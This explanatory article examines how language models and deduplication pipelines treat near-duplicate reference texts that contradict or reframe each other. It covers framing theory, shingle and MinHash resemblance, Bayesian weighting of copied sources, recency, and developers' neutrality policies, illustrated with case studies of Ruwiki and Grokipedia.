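# How language models handle near-duplicate reference sources that contradict or reframe each other

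## Near-duplicate sources, framing and knowledge conflicts

Large language models take much of their factual knowledge from reference texts such as encyclopedias, almanacs and textbooks, and from the websites that copy them. People revise these texts and rewrite them for other readers, so a passage often exists in several versions that differ by only a few words. A model asked about the passage has to follow one version, blend them, or report that they differ.

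- Original: "The Ostrel Dam project, completed in 1962, brought electricity to the capital and relocated 4,000 villagers."
- Changed fact: "The Ostrel Dam project, completed in 1962, brought electricity to the capital and relocated 14,000 villagers."
- Loaded wording: "The Ostrel Dam project, completed in 1962, brought electricity to the capital and uprooted 4,000 villagers."

A near-duplicate is a text that shares most of its wording with another because someone copied one from the other, or copied both from a third. The definition includes the common origin because it limits what the copies prove. Ten pages copied from one entry are closer to one independent source than to ten. Readers usually can't see where a text came from, but shared wording suggests a common origin. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, point out that people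 rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote a shared source.

The sentence with 14,000 contradicts the original. At most one of the figures is right, and someone could check them against the resettlement records. The sentence with "uprooted" is a reframed version, a near-duplicate that keeps the checkable facts but changes the framing. Nobody could determine from an archive whether "relocated" or "uprooted" is the correct verb. Both sentences can be true, but "uprooted" makes the event sound like an injury, while "relocated" makes it sound like public works.

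A rough test is whether both versions could be true at once, in the same sense. The test gets harder to apply as the wording gets stronger. If an editor writes "expelled", the sentence means the villagers were forced out, which is false if they signed agreements and left with compensation.

Territorial disputes are harder still. Suppose that Velia governs the city of Port Sarn, while Morland claims it and most foreign governments side with Morland. Two editors who agree on all of that can still write "Port Sarn is a city in Velia" and "Port Sarn is a city in Morland", as editors of rival encyclopedias do with real places. If "in" means "belonging to", the sentences contradict each other, even though they differ by only one word and that word looks like a choice of label. The sensible treatment is to separate the claims in each sentence, because the versions agree about who governs the city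 but contradict each other about which country it belongs to.

### What framing means

The concept of framing comes from communication research. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular way of seeing the subject. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement or recommend a remedy, but need not do all four. His example is American foreign news during the cold war, which picked out civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

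Salience here means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is. Writers raise it by placing information prominently, repeating it, or tying it to familiar symbols. They lower it by leaving things out, and Entman thought omissions could matter as much as inclusions. An edition that ends the dam sentence at "the capital" is an example of framing rather than contradiction. It omits a fact but contradicts nothing in the original, so a fact-checker who looks only for false statements will pass it.

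People have long disagreed about how much the word "frame" should cover. In the narrow sense, a frame is one of several logically equivalent wordings. Entman retells a classic experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble, compared with 22% when it read "400 people will die".

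*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes such equivalence frames from emphasis frames, which draw attention to different aspects of one issue. For example, a writer on homelessness can emphasize children's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters, which are different pieces of information. A review that Brugman cites found that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames.

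Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, object that Entman's definition is too loose to be useful. If choosing different facts counts as framing, an effect on the audience may come from one set of facts being more persuasive, and framing becomes another name for persuasion. They would return to defining framing as variation in how the same information is presented. The same objection applies to experiments on models. If a model's summary changes after a researcher replaces "relocated" with "uprooted", the wording is the likely cause, but if the researcher also added a paragraph on ruined farms, the model may have responded to the new information instead.

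The narrow definition is also imprecise. Brugman notes that logically equivalent sentences can convey different information, because a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that a third oppose it, hints at their own view. Verbs like "relocated" and "uprooted" are not even strictly equivalent. The broad definition is still more useful for reference texts, since an editor can slant an entry by choosing which facts to include, without changing how they are worded, but it matters which kind of change an experiment made.

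Entman cautions that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, because they bring their own mental habits. Likewise, a slanted source in a language model's training data or prompt does not prove that the model's answer will be slanted.

### How a model meets rival versions

Both versions of the dam entry can appear in a model's training data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to predict enormous amounts of text, and the information retained in the weights is called parametric knowledge. Both versions can also reach the model after training through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt for the model to use in its answer.

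A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between pieces of information available to a model by either route. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, sort these conflicts into three kinds:

| Kind of conflict | Where the disagreement lies | With the dam entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context-memory | Between the prompt and the weights | The model learned 4,000 in training; a retrieved page has 14,000 |
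| Inter-context | Between passages in the prompt | A search returns one page with each figure |
| Intra-memory | Within the weights | The model trained on both figures, and its answer shifts with the phrasing of the question |

These conflicts can occur together. A model trained on both figures, for example, may also receive two pages that disagree. The kind of conflict doesn't determine what the model should do. The retrieved page probably deserves more trust than the model's weights if the training text is out of date, but less if somebody planted an error on the page.

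The classification fits contradictions much better than reframed versions. "Uprooted 4,000 villagers" and "relocated 4,000 villagers" do not contradict each other factually, so a system that looks for incompatible answers will find no conflict, even though it may still have to choose between the two verbs.

### How engineers measure near-duplicates

The versions a model sees in training depend on deduplication, a cleaning step that removes a large amount of copied text. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a language model with a published data pipeline, removing exact copies eliminated 66% of the documents, and removing near-duplicates then eliminated 24% of the remainder. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), near-duplicate removal cut the web text, excluding the non-English portion, from 111 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 52.7 trillion.

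The usual measure goes back to Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*. Take every run of *w* consecutive words in a document, and call each run a shingle. With *w* = 5, the first shingle covers words 1 to 5, the next covers words 2 to 6, and so on, which gives *n* − 4 shingles for a text of *n* words. If *S(A)* and *S(B)* are the sets of distinct shingles in two documents, their resemblance is

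|*S(A)* ∩ *S(B)*| / |*S(A)* ∪ *S(B)*|,

the number they share divided by the number that occur in either. It runs from 0 to 1.

Changing one word in the middle of a 40-word passage alters five of its 36 five-word shingles. The two versions share the other 31 and have 41 distinct shingles between them, so their resemblance is 31/41, or 0.76. The same change in a 400-word passage leaves 391 of 401 shared, or 0.98. (Both figures assume that no shingle repeats within a passage.) The edit has the same effect on the facts in both passages, but a filter with a duplicate threshold of 0.8 will keep both short versions and silently discard one of the long ones.

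Filters of this sort exist. The makers of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, used five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8. But the outcome for the short pair depends on details that look minor:

- The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also has a threshold of 0.8 but uses runs of five characters. Swapping one eight-letter word for another in a 40-word passage then leaves a resemblance of roughly 0.9, and the short pair counts as a duplicate.
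- Reflection AI adds a comparison by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. One substitution in 40 words is a 97.5% match on the usual scale.
- Many filters are probabilistic, because nobody can compare billions of documents pair by pair.

MinHash, the probabilistic method, uses a hash function to turn each shingle into an effectively random number and keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their resemblance. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature. The software then splits each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and looks for documents that agree on an entire band, which happens for a pair of resemblance *s* with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a large public collection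 of web text, used 14 bands of eight. With these settings, pairs at 0.75 match 77% of the time and pairs at 0.85 match 98.8%. For the short pair, at 0.76, the formula gives about 79%, so whether both versions survive depends on chance.

Resemblance also misses copied passages inside longer pages. If a website copies a 400-word entry into a 4,000-word article, the two documents share only about a tenth of their shingles, so deduplication keeps both. Broder's other measure, containment, divides the number of shared shingles by the number in one document, and for the entry it would be 1. The *Wieszcz-XIX* team ran a containment test after deduplication and found that about 6% of sampled documents still had at least half their content in another document.

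None of these measures can distinguish a contradiction from a reframing. In the dam sentence, changing 4,000 to 14,000 leaves a resemblance of 0.71, and changing "relocated" to "uprooted" leaves 0.60. The scores differ only because the number is nearer the end of the sentence. Lee and colleagues found that near-duplicates in web text were often machine-made pages, identical except for details such as names, places and dates, which is a good reason to remove them. But names and dates are also where two encyclopedia entries may contradict each other.

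When a filter finds a match, developers need a rule for which text to keep. Reflection AI ranks documents by source priority, document quality and fixed tie-breaking rules, and drops the lower-ranked one. The *Wieszcz-XIX* team kept the longest text. Ranking sources may favour the more accurate version on average, but neither rule compares the documents' factual claims.

Discarded copies can also affect training. The pipeline in *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates and records how many the cluster held, so that engineers can repeat much-copied texts in training. If a cluster mixed two versions of an entry, the count for the version kept would include copies of the other. This matters because the number of copies can sway a model's answer. Even after the training text is deduplicated, a retrieval search may still return every copy.

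### Three senses of recency

"Recent" has three meanings in this literature, and authors often don't distinguish between them. Suppose a 1985 edition gives a figure of 4,000, a 2020 edition gives 14,000, and a model answers 14,000. Saying that the model preferred the more recent source would be ambiguous.

A document has recency of date when its stated publication or revision date is later than another document's. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of recency by adding invented dates to the start of otherwise unchanged passages. All seven models they tested moved passages with newer dates up a search ranking.

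Recency of position means that a passage comes later in the prompt. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) uses "recency" in this sense, to describe better performance on information near the end of the input, and "primacy" for the same effect at the beginning.

Recency of training means how late in training a model saw a text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could then distinguish names in the earliest set from names in the latest with over 90% accuracy. So models do carry some trace of when they learned something. However, the six sets were about different people and never contradicted each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model favours the later of two conflicting versions.

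Some studies confuse a source's position in the prompt with its date. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) moves the correct record up and down a list of search results, such as flights, and describes the later places as "more recent information", although a flight at the bottom of a list is no newer than one at the top. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) separates date from position and finds that models generally follow the newer source better when it also comes later in the prompt. An experiment that always lists its documents from oldest to newest would therefore attribute part of the effect of order to date.

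The date on a near-duplicate may be a poor guide to how current its information is. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor edits, such as typo fixes, that reset the date without changing the substance. A site that reposts the 1985 dam entry today gives it a 2026 date, whether or not anyone has rechecked the figure.

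## What careful and honest handling would require

To judge how well a model handles rival versions of a passage, a researcher needs a standard for how it should handle them. When the versions disagree about how many villagers left to make way for the Ostrel Dam, probability theory provides most of that standard, because each version is evidence about something that happened. Probability theory gives almost no help in choosing between "relocated" and "uprooted", so the standard for that choice has to come from norms of honest reporting, which Wikipedia's editors and some AI developers have written down.

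### What a copy is worth

Suppose two web pages about the dam give 4,000 and a third gives 14,000. A reader with no other information considers the two figures equally likely. An author who looks the figure up gets it right 80% of the time.

Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds on a figure by the probability of that report if the figure is right, divided by its probability if the figure is wrong. A report of 4,000 multiplies the odds on 4,000 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a report of 14,000 divides them by 4. If all three authors worked independently, two reports of 4,000 and one of 14,000 change even odds on 4,000 to 4 × 4 / 4, or 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

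If the second author copied the first, the second page would give 4,000 whether or not the figure is right, so it adds no evidence. That leaves one report on each side and a probability of 0.50.

Usually the reader can only suspect copying. Suppose the second page is a copy with probability 0.9 and independent otherwise. It would then give 4,000 with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the figure is right, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it is wrong. The ratio is only 1.07, and the probability that 4,000 is right is about 0.52.

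| How the second page came about | Factor it adds to the odds on 4,000 | Probability that 4,000 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4 | 0.80 |
| Copied, with a check that catches half of all errors | 2 | 0.67 |
| Copied with probability 0.9, otherwise independent | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Copied without a check | 1 | 0.50 |

The row with a check matters because editors sometimes verify what they borrow. If an editor would have caught and corrected a wrong figure half the time, the decision to keep 4,000 is additional evidence for it. Unfortunately, checked and unchecked copies look identical on the page.

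Copies of a source add little evidence for its claim. If ten pages give 4,000, one gives 14,000, and each page is independent and four times as likely to be right as wrong, the odds on 4,000 are about 262,000 to 1. If the first of the ten is independent but each of the other nine has a 90% chance of being a copy of it, the odds fall to about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance that 4,000 is right.

People seem to have some grasp of this. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* reports two experiments in which participants saw a growing number of supporting claims on a mock social media site. When there were only a few claims, participants gave repeated claims from one source about as much weight as claims from independent sources, but they gave the independent ones more weight as the numbers grew.

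### How to tell who copied

A reader usually has to infer the copying from the sources themselves. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method based on shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely give the same wrong answer by chance.

Let ε be the probability that an independent source is wrong about a given item, *n* the number of possible wrong values, and *c* the probability that a copier copies any given value instead of finding it independently. If all wrong values are equally likely, two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability

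*n* × (ε/*n*)² = ε²/*n*.

If one of them copies from the other, the probability is

*c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*.

With ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8, these come to 0.0004 and 0.16, so a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. A shared correct value multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5. If the initial probability of copying is 20%, one shared error raises it to 99%, while ten shared correct values raise it only to 61%.

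The factor of 400 depends heavily on *n*. If only two wrong answers are plausible, a shared error multiplies the odds by about 8. The factor also shrinks if one wrong answer is much more popular than the rest. Dong and colleagues mention out-of-date values as a typical case. Two encyclopedias with the same obsolete population figure may each have taken it from the same old census.

Another problem is that nobody can spot a shared error without knowing the truth, which is what the reader wanted to find out. The researchers' program therefore starts with a guess about which sources are copies, discounts their votes, picks the most likely values, and uses those values to revise its guess about copying, then repeats the process. A later version also estimates how accurate each source is.

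In one example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. One source is right about all five. Two others copied from a fourth and added some errors of their own, and because of that group, a simple vote gives the wrong answer for three of the scientists. A program that discounts the copies gets four right, and one that also gives more weight to the more accurate source gets all five.

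The same method did well on real data. The researchers took a data set from an earlier study, with 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and tried to work out each book's authors. For 100 books they checked the results against the covers:

| Method | Share of books with the right author list |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting stores by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
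| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Discounting copies and weighting by accuracy | 87% |
| The same, also allowing for similar author lists | 89% |

Being widely copied was no sign of quality. A simple vote among the ten stores that others seemed to copy most got 58% right. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring the copying did worse than a simple vote. Copies agree with each other, so a program that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will give them more weight.

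Shared wording makes it easier to detect that near-duplicates have a common origin, but that origin may be correct. If two encyclopedias print the same sentence because both took it from the resettlement records, they should count as roughly one source, and that source is probably the best available. Discounting copies shows how many independent sources there are, but one good source can still outweigh several poor ones.

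The method can also fail when sources copy only some of their values. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of sources colluding to replace a true value with a false one, against 25 ordinary sources. When the colluding sources copied everything from one leader, even 1,000 of them failed. But when the leader was right about everything else, and the others copied only 80% of its values and filled in the rest at random, four were enough to falsify one value. By the same logic, a site that reproduces an encyclopedia faithfully but changes one figure will look like a reliable, independent source for that figure.

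### When a later date counts

The bookstore study covered only facts that stay fixed, such as who wrote a book. Many entries in a reference work concern things that change, and for those the date of a statement is evidence too.

How much a source's age counts against it depends on how fast the fact changes. If changes come at random at an average rate of λ per year, a statement that was true *t* years ago is still true with probability e^(−λ*t*). If a town changes its mayor every four years on average, λ is 0.25, and a page that was correct two years ago still names the right mayor with probability e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

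| Fact | Changes per year | Still holds after 2 years | Still holds after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of a town | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Name of a street | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| A person's birth date | 0 | 1 | 1 |

While λ*t* is small, the chance that a statement has expired is roughly λ*t*, so the case for preferring a newer page grows in proportion to the rate of change. A birth date doesn't change, so λ is zero and the formula gives no reason to prefer a page from 2026 to one from 1985. The formula also assumes that changes happen at random, which isn't true of mayors leaving office, so the date of the last election is a better guide when it is known.

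Database engineers have long chosen how to handle conflicting values based on the kind of fact. *Data Fusion* (Dong and Naumann, 2009), a tutorial on merging databases, lists rules for resolving conflicts, with examples of where each might apply. It suggests the most recent value for an address, a majority vote for a rating, and one designated authority for a date of birth. The rule closest to reporting a dispute is "Escalate", which leaves the conflict unresolved and passes on all the conflicting values.

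The number of villagers who moved for a dam in 1962 does not change, but a later edition may report it more accurately if its editor found a mistake. Whether to trust the new figure depends on how often editors fix errors and how often they introduce them. Suppose the old figure has a 0.8 probability of being right. If editors correct 30% of wrong figures and accidentally spoil 2% of right ones, a changed figure is correct with probability 0.06/0.076, or 0.79. If they correct only 5% of wrong figures, that probability falls to 0.01/0.026, or 0.38, and the reader should prefer the old edition. The reader can't tell these cases apart from the later date alone. A note that the new figure comes from newly opened archives would be much stronger evidence than the date.

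Dates can also be misleading. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give examples in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* of false reports that spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. The airline had filed for bankruptcy in 2002. In September 2008 an article about that filing, accurate when it was written, reappeared online without its original date. Investors took it for news, and the share price collapsed.

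A later change of wording is even weaker evidence about the event. If the 2020 edition has "uprooted" where the 1985 edition had "relocated", the reason may be a new editor, house style or government. The editor may also have read interviews with the villagers, but then the interviews are the evidence, and a careful edition would cite them. The date is still useful evidence about usage. Names change, so someone who wants to know what people call a city today should prefer a recent atlas.

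### Why neither counts nor dates settle a wording

The calculations for copies and dates all depend on a claim that could be true or false, such as "4,000 villagers moved". Reports of 4,000 count as evidence because they are more likely if that claim is true. When two editors agree on everything that happened but choose different verbs, there is no such claim, because either editor could have written either sentence about the same events. If nine out of ten encyclopedias use "relocated", a reader learns that it is the usual word in encyclopedias but learns nothing more about the villagers.

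The choice between wordings can still rest on facts. The most useful question is probably what a word implies. "Uprooted" suggests that people lost homes they were attached to and had little say in it. A reader can check whether the villagers voted on the move, whether the police were present, and how many villagers went back to visit. If soldiers burned the houses, "relocated" is the misleading word, even though it sounds more neutral.

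A reader can also ask who uses the term. If "uprooted" appears only in leaflets from the villagers' association, and "relocated" only in press releases from the dam authority, each word is one side's term, and an honest writer would attribute it or find a plainer verb. If historians with no stake in the dispute also write "uprooted", attributing the word only to the villagers would be misleading.

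Finally, the model should compare the versions side by side to check what each one leaves out, because an omission can't be seen by reading one version alone.

These questions won't always settle which source to prefer. Two people who know everything about the Ostrel valley can still disagree about whether the gains justified the losses, and their choice of verb may only express that disagreement. An honest account then has to report the disagreement and find a fair way to do so.

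### Written policies on contested questions

Wikipedia has the most developed rules for handling conflicting accounts. Under its neutral point of view policy, editors should describe disputes without taking part in them. They should not state opinions as facts, so an article may report that a named historian called a policy shameful but may not call it shameful in Wikipedia's own voice. Editors should also avoid presenting undisputed facts as opinions. If nobody seriously disputes that 4,000 villagers moved, writing that "the government claims" 4,000 moved wrongly suggests that the number is in doubt.

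Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, editors should also give each view published in reliable sources weight in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Support among the general public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count, and a general article may omit a view held by a tiny minority.

Wikipedia's policy recommends nonjudgmental wording but makes an exception for established names. Editors may write "Boston Massacre" even though "massacre" is a judgement, because nearly everyone uses that name. In this case Wikipedia does choose between terms by how widely they are used, because readers need to recognize the subject.

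The developers' policies address a different situation, in which a chatbot answers one person at a time and can be asked what it thinks. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI issued a revised version on 29 October 2026 and presented it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five values is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model would fail to be truthful about its uncertainty if it had seen both figures for the dam, had no good reason to choose between them, and gave one with full confidence.

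*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side on contested questions when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This matters for reframed versions because a user who asks why the dam "uprooted" the villagers has already chosen a frame, and the easiest way to please that user is to repeat it. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its release notes as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A question about why the dam displaced 14,000 people contains such a premise if the evidence for that number is poor.

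Most of the rules in the Spec are defaults. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override rules at the top level, and only OpenAI can set those at the second. Developers can change rules at the third level, and users can lift those at the fourth by asking explicitly. Rules at the lowest level stop applying whenever the context makes clear that they should. So a publisher that builds a chatbot on GPT could presumably have it follow a house style on whether Port Sarn is in Velia or Morland, although the rules on honesty would limit this.

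Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed weight more directly. In February 2025 OpenAI asked its models to explain how much support each view has and to divide attention accordingly, which closely resembles Wikipedia's due weight. OpenAI also held then that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", a line quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with the August version and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach the model much about hard cases. That complaint is serious for contested wording, because nearly every case that matters there is hard. OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

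Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, at various stages of training. It publishes the document partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. The constitution says Claude should not create false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication, so an answer can be deceptive in its framing even if every sentence is accurate.

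Every short answer emphasizes some things and omits others, so the rule can only forbid selection that leaves the reader with a false impression. An answer about how much power the Ostrel Dam generates can leave out the villagers without misleading anyone, but leaving them out is deceptive if the question is whether the dam was good for the region.

The constitution also says that in political and moral disputes, Claude should by default use neutral rather than loaded terms, give balanced information where a question is genuinely contested, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Anthropic had already put similar guidance into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that this guidance included being able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing an opposing view well enough that its supporters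 would accept the description as their own.

The policies differ in detail, but a single answer about the dam could satisfy all of them:

> The Ostrel Dam was completed in 1962 and brought electricity to the capital. Most accounts say 4,000 villagers had to move, though they seem to share one source. A later edition gives 14,000 and doesn't explain the change. The villagers' association calls the move an uprooting, while the dam authority calls it a relocation.

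This answer gives the agreed facts without qualification, states how good the evidence for each figure is, and attributes the loaded words to the people who use them. Testing is needed to find out whether deployed models write answers like this.

### False balance, and who decides the weight

Reporting both sides can mislead as badly as picking the wrong one. In the earlier case of ten independent sources for 4,000 and one for 14,000, the odds were about 262,000 to 1 in favor of 4,000. If a model answers "sources disagree on whether the figure was 4,000 or 14,000", its statement is true, but a reader who knows nothing else will think the two figures are about equally likely. This false balance is attractive to anyone who wants to avoid complaints, since neither side can point to a false statement.

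The written policies already address this objection. Wikipedia's editors don't have to present a fringe theory as equal to mainstream scholarship, and an article on the Earth doesn't have to set out the case that it is flat. Anthropic says in the constitution that its call for balance does not permit false balance. Claude should be reticent on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

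For questions of fact, this reply seems right. The calculation for copied sources shows that a model should state how well supported each version is, taking into account how many independent sources support it, rather than aim for balance. If nine of the ten sources were unchecked copies of the tenth, the odds would be even, and "sources disagree" would be a fair summary.

But due weight, as Wikipedia defines it, depends on prominence in reliable sources, and copying inflates prominence. If forty newspapers carry one agency report, the agency's view will look forty times as prominent as if only one had carried it. An editor can correct for this by tracing the report to its origin, but the rule doesn't require it, and tracing is slow. Weighting by prominence also favours people who publish. The dam authority has a press office and the villagers may not, so the published record could contain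 a hundred descriptions of the move from the authority's side and two from the villagers', regardless of who was right.

Then somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. On Wikipedia, editors decide through open discussion that outsiders can read and join. For a chatbot, the developer decides, mostly through training that users can't inspect. That fits poorly with OpenAI's stated preference, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for AI that more people can understand and help shape over AI that a few people control. But a developer can't give up the role by staying silent about wording, because a model that describes the dam must use some verb, and without guidance the training data will determine which one.

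Critics suspect that the developers' idea of neutrality follows politics. When Anthropic published its method for checking Claude's political even-handedness in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* pointed out that the answers rewarded in training could include lines about respecting traditional values and institutions. It concluded that Anthropic was aligning Claude with current political demands in the United States. The evidence for that motive is thin, since a fair summary of conservative views would have to mention traditional values under any government. But the underlying concern is sound, because a developer who defines neutral as midway between two parties has to move the midpoint whenever a party moves, even if the evidence on, say, the effects of a tax has not changed. The midpoint would also be different in a country with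 different parties.

Due weight therefore works well against false balance on facts but much less well on framing. Evidence can show that 14,000 deserves a passing mention or none, but not that "uprooted" deserves 30% of the attention, because that share depends on whether one counts historians, newspapers, governments or villagers, and each count is defensible. A model can still disclose which count it used. For example, "Most histories call it a relocation, and nearly all of them rely on a report by the dam authority" gives the reader both the weight and a way to dispute it.

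## How rival versions of encyclopedias differ

Ruwiki and Grokipedia both started largely as copies of Wikipedia and then diverged from it. Ruwiki's editors copied Russian Wikipedia and altered it to comply with Russian law. Grokipedia is in English and is written and revised by Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Researchers have compared both with Wikipedia article by article.

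### Ruwiki

In June 2023, Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a fork of Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared about 1.9 million of its pages with the Russian Wikipedia articles of the same title. They used page histories to separate Ruwiki's edits from changes that Wikipedia's volunteers made after Ruwiki copied the articles. Both sites run on the same software, which gives every saved version of a page an identification number, and the copied versions kept theirs. If the newest Ruwiki version of a page appeared in Wikipedia's history, the page was an unaltered copy. If not, the researchers compared it with the last version that both sites shared, so the differences came from Ruwiki's editors.

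Judged by its average page, Ruwiki would look like a faithful copy of Russian Wikipedia, because its editors left 97.3% of the pages unchanged. Another 0.9% were unavailable. The editors changed 33,664 pages, or 1.75%, and on nearly half of these they changed only elements such as categories, tags and images. But the original versions of the edited pages draw about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, though this doesn't measure how many people read them on Ruwiki. Wikipedia's volunteers had also undone each other's edits on these pages almost twice as often as on the unchanged ones, which suggests that the topics were already in dispute. Ruwiki's editors changed 77.5% of the pages linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

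To sort the edits, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini summarize each one in at most 40 words. They then grouped similar summaries into eight clusters and had the model name them. At first, only 1.6% of the edits in the cluster named "LGBT Rights and History" fitted that name. The researchers had the model reassign the edits that didn't fit and added a category for everything else. After that, 92% of the edits fitted, though the judge was again GPT-4o-mini.

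| Category | Share of classified edits | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | 24.2% | Places in occupied regions move from Ukraine to Russia |
| Metadata | 18.2% | New templates and geographical classifications |
| Cultural metadata | 11.8% | Labels for location, age or gender, such as "18+" |
| Terms for the war in Ukraine | 11.2% | Broader terms replace "invasion" and "war" |
| Editing cautions | 10.4% | A notice asking editors to take care disappears |
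| Sanctions | 8.2% | The link between the sanctions and Ukraine disappears |
| Medicines | 5.3% | Drug pages gain tags about Russian law |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% | Changes to pages on LGBT topics and people |
| Other | 10.2% | |

About 44% of the classified edits concern territory, terminology or sanctions. That is roughly 13,400 pages, or 0.7% of all the pages compared.

Three examples from the study show how different these edits can be:

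- Wikipedia's article on Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, put it in "Kherson region, Ukraine". Ruwiki has "Kherson region of Russia". This is a change of fact, because the region can't belong to both countries, although the fact is one of sovereignty and most governments reject Russia's claim.
- The article on Vladimir Samokish, who is under international sanctions, explained that they were "due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine". Ruwiki's editors cut the explanation and kept the list of countries. What remains is true, so this is a change of framing, by omission.
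- The article on *Svoya igra*, a television quiz, gave its broadcast time as Sundays at 15:00. Ruwiki has weekends at 15:00, an ordinary change of fact and possibly just an update.

Judging by the category descriptions, the territorial edits are mostly contradictions, while the edits to terminology and sanctions, about 19% of the total, are mostly reframing. This is a rough estimate because Trokhymovych and colleagues sorted the edits by topic, not by whether they changed facts or framing. Their data end in September 2023 and exclude articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch.

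Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on it. If a training corpus contained both Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia, a filter for near-duplicates would probably keep only one version of most of the pages Ruwiki has edited.

### How much of Grokipedia is copied

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. It doesn't share Wikipedia's software or page histories, so researchers can only compare finished texts.

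Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, did this for 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, in the week it opened. They used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *u* and *v* is cosine similarity,

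*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. The researchers cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens, paired each chunk with its closest match in the other encyclopedia's article, and averaged the scores.

About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence. These had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.77 for the articles without the notice. Some articles without the notice were still copies. For example, both encyclopedias' entries on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India contained the error "Commissioned on 1996". Articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial had an average similarity of 0.73, and 93% of them lacked the notice.

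A similarity score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the words are the same, and two articles written independently about the same power station would still score well above zero. The measure also can't detect the changes that matter most for rival versions. Replacing "relocated" with "uprooted", or 4,000 with 14,000, would barely change the vector of a 250-token chunk. Triedman and Mantzarlis warn that the method can miss a single loaded word or a switch from active to passive voice. A lower score doesn't show whether the new text contradicts the old one, slants it or just adds detail.

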